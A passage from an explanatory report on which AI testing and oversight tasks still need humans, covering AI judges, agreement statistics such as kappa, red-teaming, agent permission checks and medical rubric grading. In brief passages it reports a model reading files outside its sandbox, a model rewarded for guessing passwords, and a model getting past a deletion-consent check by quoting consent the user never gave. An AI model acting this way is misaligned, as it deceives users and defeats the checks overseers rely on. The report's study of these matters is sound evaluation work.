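# Which AI evaluation and oversight tasks still need humans, and when that ends

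## The jobs people do in testing and overseeing AI

Companies that build AI test each model before they release it and monitor it afterwards. For a long time people did nearly all of this work. They decided what counted as a good answer, wrote the questions, marked the results, tried to break the system and approved the product. Language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents, now do part of each of these jobs. The best-known case is the AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of an AI system in place of a human grader. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls AI judges the dominant way of evaluating language models.

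Whether the work still needs people depends on the task, because "human oversight" covers very different jobs. It includes a physician writing down what a safe answer about chest pain must contain, and a programmer clicking "approve" fifty times in an afternoon.

### Eight jobs, followed through one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a long account of its testing, the *System Card* (2026). Vetted users can get the same model with looser safeguards as Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic ran many of its tests on that version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page already lists a successor, but the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 is detailed enough to show all eight jobs: setting criteria, building tasks and reference answers, grading, red-teaming, investigating behaviour, approving actions, checking the automated checkers, and deciding on release.

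Setting criteria means defining what counts as dangerous or good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, sets one threshold at a model that could substitute for the few specialists able to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. To test for this, Anthropic gave its outside experts a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading answers. This one was a scale for how much the model helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Medical rubrics are more detailed. A physician might write that an answer about chest pain must tell the reader to call an ambulance and must not suggest waiting overnight. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, applied 41,180 physician criteria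 to 3,474 summaries. About 70% of the criteria specified content to include, and the rest specified content to avoid.

The next job is to supply the tasks and, where a task has a right answer, the reference answer. In a test called CoBench, Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a fault. The reference answer is the cause that Anthropic's engineers identified at the time. People also wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions behind the company's main behavioural test.

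An AI judge grades each CoBench diagnosis against the reference. Human experts graded the biology and chemistry exercises, and they did not always agree. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0. Grading also includes a good deal of annotation, in which people are paid to label, rank, write or correct data used to train or test AI. Anthropic buys annotation through data-work platforms, whose workers choose between answers, judge safety and write attacks.

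Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual attacks, which people write, from automated ones, which a model or template generates, and mixed ones, which people start and software multiplies. Testers used all three kinds on Fable 5.1. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many tasks. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try 200 risky queries and got useful information on two.

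Investigating behaviour is more open-ended, because the investigator wants to know what the model tends to do and why, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model probed the new model and another scored the results. Staff also read hundreds of transcripts. Two of the more worrying findings came from outside this automated audit. Manual review during training showed that some practice tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. An outside partner caught the model reading files outside its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which a test runs), which Anthropic acknowledges its own evaluations had missed.

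An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, may try to delete files or publish code, and a person or an automated system has to approve the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user before each command or file change. This safeguard works only if the approval is real. During pilot use inside Anthropic, a check required the user's explicit consent to a deletion, and Fable 5.1 got past it by quoting consent that the user had never written.

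When AI systems do the grading, attacking and investigating, their output needs checking too. One security test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An AI judge confirms that the attack used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's runs the model being tested was also the judge. The main reason to trust the judge is that its verdicts were compared with those of experts who had audited a set of attempts. AI now does some of this checking as well. Anthropic had an older model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of its alignment findings with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but pointed to a few omissions, and Anthropic's staff published a reply.

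Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. The decision depends on judgment as well as thresholds, because models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the remaining checks for the highest-risk categories as largely "vibe checks".

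### Why a job may need a person

The simplest reason to give a job to a person is that the person does it more accurately than a model. In one exercise, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The plant disease specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. This reason will no longer apply once models are accurate enough, which may happen quickly.

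When a test measures people's opinions, an AI judge can only be scored on how well it agrees with them. MT-Bench, a standard test of AI judges, records which of two answers human experts preferred, so a judge that disagrees with the experts is wrong by definition. JudgeBench, another standard test, records which answer is objectively correct, so a judge could in principle beat the people who made the test. Anthropic ran into the same limit as MT-Bench when it measured how well its model could manipulate an audience. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its refusal training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two simulated influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated users, and its threshold depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and go on believing what it told them. A better simulation would reduce this doubt, but people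 would still be needed to show that it was better.

People must also check the automated graders, though this can take far fewer people than grading everything by hand. Before using an AI judge on Google's summaries, *Does the Citation Matter?* tested it on 3,000 older answers that already had 6,200 physician grades. However, the physicians had graded those answers on just 34 widely shared criteria, whereas 85% of the criteria in the new study were specific to a single question. With this kind of evidence, it is often hard to know how far to trust a judge on items that people did not check.

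The last reason is law or legitimacy. A rule may require a human decision-maker, or the public may not accept a verdict from a machine or from the company selling it. Ahmad and colleagues list reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest" among the benefits of outside red-teamers. Anthropic wants its external reviewers' judgement to carry weight with the public and bars anyone with a financial interest in the company. Voluntary arrangements like these can become law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. More accurate AI would not directly remove this reason, which lasts until legislators or the public change their minds.

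A job can need a human for several of these reasons. An outside biologist who red-teams a model may know more than the model does and may also make the result more credible. The biologist could still add credibility after the model has caught up in knowledge.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Most evidence about AI judges measures their agreement with people. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, is simple to understand but easy to inflate. If a physician accepts 80% of a set of answers, a judge that accepts every answer without reading it will agree with her 80% of the time.

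Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two graders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders agree on 85 of 100 yes/no items. If each says yes half the time, they would agree by chance on 50% of items (25% both yes, 25% both no), so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each says yes 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. The same 85 matches are much weaker evidence in the second case that the graders see the same thing. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of exactly 0. Norman and colleagues put the kappa of a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench at about 0.48, though they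 leave ties out of the raw agreement figure, which may account for part of the gap between the two numbers.

Medical studies often report macro-F1 instead. An F1 score for the verdict "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of the criteria actually met that it found. Macro-F1 averages that score with the matching one for "not met", so a judge cannot do well by favouring the more common verdict. Any of these statistics should be compared with the level of agreement among human experts, because experts also disagree with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared one group of 90 physicians with another of 45 to learn what level of agreement is reasonable to expect from an AI judge.

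An automated judge can be reliable, meaning it gives the same verdict each time, without being valid, meaning its verdicts are right. A judge that always prefers whichever answer it reads first is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts are worthless. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this in two widely deployed judges, which were highly repeatable but markedly biased by the order of the answers. Consistency is easier to show than validity, so buyers of automated grading have reason to be wary when it is offered as proof of quality.

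### Three end points

Someone who asks when AI will take over a job may mean any of three dates. Parity is the date when AI does the job as well as the people now doing it. No added value is the date when a person working with the AI does no better than the AI alone. Withdrawal is the date when organisations stop using people for the job, regardless of how well the AI does it.

These need not happen in that order. Suppose a person and an AI system each catch 80% of the faults in a batch, and their misses are independent. They are at parity, but together they catch 96%, because only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults slip past both. The person still adds a good deal, along with a second set of false alarms. Or suppose the AI is weaker than the person, but the person habitually accepts its verdicts. The pair then does no better than the AI alone, so the person stops adding value before the AI reaches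 parity.

The sequence can be untidy in practice, as with the approval of agents' commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action, and compares it with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier did far better on this measure, but the testers were clicking through prompts in somebody else's code, so matching them is a low standard. They stopped just six commands that the classifier allowed, so a system in which either could refuse would have caught 89.6%.

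Users stopped answering permission prompts at different times. Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether, with nothing replacing the human check. Enterprise customers still had to opt in to the classifier, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

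Developers rapidly took up AI judges for grading from 2023. On JudgeBench, where guessing would get about half the items right, Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% accuracy for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. They give no score for human graders on the same items, so the results don't show when, or whether, AI judges matched them. But many developers had handed over everyday grading at least two years before there was a judge as accurate on hard questions as Opus 4.6.

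## How closely AI judges match human graders

Norman and colleagues trace AI judging back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The study found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to maths and had six models answer them. They then showed pairs of answers to 58 people, mostly graduate students, who picked the better one or called a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted.

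On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude every comparison that either grader called a tie, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. This left 859 of the 1,343 votes used to compare GPT-4 with people. With ties included, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between people, while guessing among the three verdicts would give 33%. So GPT-4 matched people on this test, but the headline figure of over 80% describes the more clear-cut comparisons.

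The task was also easier because many of the comparisons were one-sided. The models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a weak early model from Meta. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% of the time on the closest pairs. A developer choosing between two good versions of the same product is comparing a close pair.

Zheng and colleagues reported several weaknesses in their AI judges. To measure position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, they gave the judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24% and usually chose the first answer. To measure verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, they took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the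 list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some questions it could solve when asked directly. When it wrote its own solution first and graded against that, it failed in three of the 20.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs with one answer already marked as better.

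| Benchmark | Comparisons | What the label records | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Human experts' preference | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Objective correctness | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | The benchmark's chosen answer | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

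MT-Bench barely separates the judges. The average gap between neighbours in its ranking is less than 0.01, so small differences can move a model several places. On JudgeBench, the same models' scores span a range more than four times as wide. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 models moved at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. A developer who picked a judge for maths or code by its MT-Bench rank could easily end up with a bad one.

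Position bias has almost disappeared in some judges but remains serious in others. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. When the answers swapped places, judges changed their verdicts an average of about 10% of the time on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict 37% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 2% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders still exposes the problem but requires twice as many judgments.

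Verbosity bias looks smaller still. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is reassuring about ordinary answers, but it is a weaker test than the padded lists used in 2023, because a judge with no general preference for length may still wrongly favor an answer that someone padded to sway the verdict.

These scores may understate what the models can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They did this to keep the comparison fair and prevent cut-off answers. The restriction probably matters most on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to solve the problem before it can recognise the correct answer.

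### How much raw agreement overstates

Norman and colleagues claim that raw agreement on MT-Bench overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points. Raw agreement averaged 83%, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.44, a gap of 38.6 points. They attribute the gap to MT-Bench's evenly balanced labels, which they believe raise the agreement expected by chance.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, because graders agree by chance most often when one verdict dominates. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. With that figure, their formula gives a kappa of 0.78 for a raw agreement of 85%, well above the 0.48 they report.

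Much of the discrepancy comes from ties, which kappa counts and the raw figure leaves out. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose people call a tie in 20 of every 100 comparisons and the judge never does. If the judge matches people on 83% of the other 80, it matches them on about 66 of the full 100. Chance agreement is 40%, because a judge that picked winners at random would match half of those 80. Then:

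kappa = (0.664 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.44

That is the study's average. In this example, counting ties lowers the figure from 83% to 66%, and the correction for chance accounts for the rest of the drop. The exact split depends on how often the judges called ties themselves. If chance agreement is between one third and 40%, counting ties explains about 16 to 20 of the 38.6 points, roughly half. The 2023 study supports this estimate, since GPT-4's agreement with people fell by 19 points when the researchers counted ties.

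Correcting for chance therefore still lowers agreement on MT-Bench substantially, by about 18 to 22 points. For comparisons with a clear winner, 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66 if the two winning positions are equally common. The lower figure of 0.44 also reflects a separate weakness, which is that judges pick winners where people see none. How much that weakness matters depends on the use, but it matters a great deal to someone testing whether a new model is any better than the old one.

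The average gap between raw agreement and kappa was smaller on the other benchmarks, at about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. This is mostly because the judges made fewer mistakes there, with average error rates of 21% and 9%. When the two labels are equally common, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the gap equals the error rate.

### When a judge may replace an annotator

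A kappa of 0.5 may be excellent on one task and poor on another, so a developer needs some rule for deciding when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with each annotator in turn, to see which of them better represents the rest of the group. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have labelled. It works like this:

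1. Set one annotator aside; call her Ana.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with Ana.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model. A draw counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because human labels cost more. The model beats Ana if its figure is higher than her reduced one by more than luck would explain.
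5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the model as a replacement if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the model does at least as well as Ana on 80 of 100 items, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 85, so she is slightly better. If she is an expert, the 20-point allowance is enough for the model to beat her in a standard significance test. If she is a crowd worker, the allowance is only 10 points and the model fails. Calderon and colleagues justify the difference by cost, since expert labels are expensive and the savings can justify a small loss of quality. But this also makes the test most lenient in expert work, where a mistake may do the most harm. When the stakes are high, they suggest requiring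 the model to beat more than half of the annotators.

Six models from that period took the test on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time but, with a basic prompt, did not beat any of the three experts. Results also varied within the dataset of skin lesion photographs, where the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

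The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in large annotation projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, proposes a replacement and tests both methods in simulations. The new test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. By default, the model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. In simulations with 200 items and known right answers, the new test accepted 98% of the models that were better than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. It was also better than the original test at distinguishing these two groups of models.

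On real data, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each pairing raised the pass rate to 47%. These averages include some very small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while the two GPT-5.6 models passed on about half of the 17 they attempted.

It is hard to predict which tasks models will fail from how much people disagree on them. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about loneliness, where the human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.90. Including a label from the best model cut that score to 0.61. Every model also failed on persuasion, where people agreed much less. A developer therefore has little choice but to collect human labels for the specific task and run the test.

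A model can also pass the test overall but fail to represent some groups of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all annotators pooled together. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, passed for every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators. A pass on the pooled data is not enough when the labels are meant to show what different people consider safe.

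### What the judge has to decide

AI judges tend to look better when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy emotional attachment by splitting that question into 3,147 checks on replies to 969 messages. Each check covers one written rule, such as not claiming to have a body or hobbies, or not flattering the user unprompted. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, only has to decide whether the reply breaks that rule. Huang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found them reliable. Using GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking of the 26 chatbots, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

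This is a good case for automated grading, though the stable ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The chatbots failed between 14% and 67% of their checks, so two judges could disagree about many individual replies and still rank the chatbots in nearly the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped to build the benchmark by selecting messages that had produced violations it could recognise. If it consistently misses some kind of violation, the benchmark would contain few examples of that kind, and using a different judge for the final grading would not add them.

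In a National University of Singapore study, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs at high-school level, and the same 14 then judged whether the feedback was correct. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Raw agreement can almost completely hide this failure to catch errors. If 90% of the feedback is correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% gives the right verdict 89% of the time, but its kappa is only about 0.25.

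Voting did not fix this, because nearly all the judges were too lenient. Treating feedback as suspect whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected worked much better. Even then, AICET got its most precise estimates of a model's quality by correcting for each judge's bias with human labels, which took about 200 hours of work. Of the individual judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback, at 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected about one in six correct pieces.

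Two things probably explain the contrast with EUDAIMONIA. A judge can spot flattery by reading the reply, but it has to understand the program to notice that an explanation of a bug is wrong. The Singapore judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and the best 2026 models would probably catch more errors, given their high scores on JudgeBench. However, JudgeBench always offers two answers, one of them correct, so a judge can't score well by accepting whatever it is shown. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject a wrong but plausible answer presented on its own.

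Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a tool to test how reliable AI judges are, described in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They altered answers with known scores. Some changes, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content, should not affect the verdict, while others should reverse it. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, did about as well as any of the others or better.

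Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting tend to hurt AI judges' accuracy more than changes in wording, but their data only partly support this. On a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays and to between 35% and 53% of the reformatted ones. But they gave it to only 37.5% of the unaltered copies, so blank lines and spaces can hardly be the main problem, because the judges were bad at reproducing the scores even when nothing had changed. Formatting did seem to hurt on HarmBench, a test of harmful content, where the judges gave the expected score to 68% of unaltered copies and 50% to 62% of reformatted ones. On FORTRESS, a test of misuse, paraphrasing did more harm than reformatting. Each of these experiments started from just ten answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

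The most relevant result for oversight came from a test on 16 records of AI agents at work, which a model had edited so that the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the violation in five of them, and GPT-4o, a much older model, missed two. Testing the judge on this task took more human work than running it. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before they were fit to use, largely because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits.

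### The ceiling on agreement

All of these methods compare the judge with people, so they leave little room to show improvement once the judge is about as good as a person. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each person independently finds it 90% of the time. Two people then agree 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong), close to what Zheng and colleagues found on comparisons without ties. A judge as good as a person would also score 82%. A perfect judge would score 90%, only eight points higher, because it would disagree with people whenever they were wrong.

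The 2026 judges may already be in that range. The best raw agreement in the 21-judge study was 85%, which on these assumptions would make the judge right about 94% of the time, more often than the people it is compared with. But the same 85% could also occur if many of the comparisons have no right answer and the judge has only learned what the average grader likes.

Kappa has the same limit. Calderon and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 among three MT-Bench experts, using a version of the statistic for more than two graders. The best of the 21 judges reached 0.511. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench alone, OpenAI's judges would seem to have barely improved in almost two years.

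Calderon and colleagues prove that, when annotators choose among fixed labels, a judge that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score on the Alternative Annotator Test. A judge that correctly overrules the majority loses points. The test can show that a model is an acceptable substitute for one more annotator from the same pool, but not that it is better than the pool. Often a developer only wants to know whether the model is an acceptable substitute.

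Agreement with human graders also cannot reveal mistakes that the judge shares with them, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. If a confident wrong answer fools both, their matching grades still count as a success. This is a particular worry for language models because they learn from human writing and often from human ratings.

When a question has an answer that can be verified independently, a judge can be scored on correctness instead of agreement with humans, as JudgeBench does. For other questions, graders can re-examine the cases where they disagree with the judge. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 by showing graders GPT-4's verdict when it differed from their own. The graders called the verdict reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. Some may have been too easily persuaded, but a simple agreement score would have counted all of those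 cases against GPT-4.

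## Grading work that needs an expert

Most MT-Bench graders were graduate students, and few of its questions needed professional training. An AI judge that matches these graders may still miss errors that a doctor or lawyer would catch.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested this with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field and collected two answers to each, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. The experts and GPT-4 then picked the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, where random guessing would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4 had been prompted to act as an expert. Without that instruction, its agreement with the experts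 was four points lower in both fields, which is probably a difference of one question in 25.

Members of the public recruited online agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, more often than the experts did. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models largely on ratings from non-experts. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a client. It also overlooked some advice that the experts considered harmful.

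GPT-4 is long out of date, and the grading task was hard. A rubric separates deciding what matters from judging which answer does it best, but the main question here was which answer was better overall, so each grader had to do both.

### How rubric grading works

An expert writes a list of criteria for one question and gives each a number of points, with negative points for errors. The AI judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points an answer could earn. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old who has swallowed a button battery, and a physician writes four criteria:

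| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to an emergency department now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Warns against making the child vomit | +6 | Met | Met |
| Suggests taking the battery's packaging along | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Says it is fine to wait if the child seems well | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 16/20 = 0.80 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

After the physician does this once, the judge can grade any number of answers, including those from future models. The judge's task also requires less medical knowledge than the physician's. The judge has to detect that Answer B recommends waiting, which doesn't require knowing that a swallowed battery can cause serious burns within hours.

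### Judges and doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method on 5,000 health conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the benchmark has about 48,000 criteria, and OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) followed it with HealthBench Professional, a harder set of clinical tasks. In about a third of them, physicians deliberately tried to make a model fail. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, outscored specialists who had web access and unlimited time.

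To test newer judges, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, which has 1,022 criteria. They ran 18 models three times on each conversation, so grading the answers took about 55,000 verdicts, far more than a few doctors could make by hand.

The judge was chosen by comparing nine set-ups with doctors' verdicts on 997 criteria. The set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, a measure like macro-F1. Two doctors grading independently agreed less with each other, scoring 0.756. The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run locally, and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well.

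Every judge appears to have beaten the doctors, but the researchers scored the two groups differently. They compared the doctors with each other, and the judges with final verdicts, reached after a group centred on physicians had settled the disagreements. Two doctors agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. On the other 24.4%, the final verdict must have matched one of them, because there were only two options. If the group left the agreed verdicts alone, the average doctor matched the final verdict on 75.6% plus half of 24.4%, or about 88% of criteria. Qwen's score corresponds to roughly 85%. This second comparison favours the doctors, because their own verdicts helped determine the final ones. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a good current judge applies medical criteria about as well as one doctor.

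Other medical studies from 2026 mostly found similar results. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, though all the answers came from a single model. *MedRealMM* (2026) found that model judges agreed with physicians less on criteria that earn points than on criteria that lose them (for GPT-5, chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 and 0.92). The physicians seemed more willing to give credit, so replacing them with a judge would lower scores slightly, even if the ranking of models stayed the same.

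### The nearest thing to a repeat

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the 2024 study with current models, though they use scoring scales instead of a choice between two answers. They gathered 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies and had three leading models score the same answers using the same published rubrics.

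| Clinical task | Best of the three judges | Judge with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

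Near misses, such as a score within one point on a five-point scale, count as agreement here. The best judge matched the physicians on three tasks and fell short on two, a much better result than GPT-4's in 2024. But a hospital would have to know in advance which judge to use. On step-by-step reasoning, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude. No judge was consistently strict or lenient, either. Claude's average score was 17 points below the physicians' on the published cases and four points above theirs in the emergency department.

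A small amount of expert grading fixed much of this. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of the five tasks, the resulting judge, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. Training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with physicians on step-by-step reasoning from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead of training on them helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

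Training of this kind teaches the judge one panel's standards. If the panel was lenient, PrecepTron will be lenient too, and a different panel might have graded the same answers differently. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies that give reason for caution about broader claims. In one, the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges. In the other, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which would reveal problems that an overall average hides.

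### Cheaper than a non-expert

Experts are expensive, so a company may consider hiring less qualified graders before it considers AI. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, another RAND study, compared these two cheaper options. The researchers measured each grader's average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale. With a single prompt containing the whole rubric, GPT-4.1's errors were:

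- 13.4% on essays by school pupils
- 12.0% on open-ended biology questions
- 9.8% on harmful requests
- 3.8% on records of AI agents ordering DNA

Three administrative assistants graded some of the essays, with an average error of 15.9%. Three research assistants with little biology training graded the biology answers, with an average error of 18.7%. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1's advantage at 3 points on essays and 1.5 points on biology. Only the essay result was statistically significant. The biology comparison was too small to detect a gap of less than eight points, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 and the research assistants were equally accurate.

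The difference in cost is much clearer. Grading the 48 biology answers took a research assistant about four hours and cost $240. GPT-4.1 did it in 16 seconds for $0.16, or 1/1,500 of the cost. Even at online crowd-work rates, a person would have cost about 400 times as much as the model. These figures exclude the cost of the experts who wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores used to check the results.

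This is a strong case against paying non-experts to apply a detailed rubric, especially since GPT-4.1 is now an old model. The case for replacing the biologists is weaker because the study treats their scores as correct and never compares GPT-4.1 with another biologist. The biology answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of a leading model.

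### When the experts barely agree

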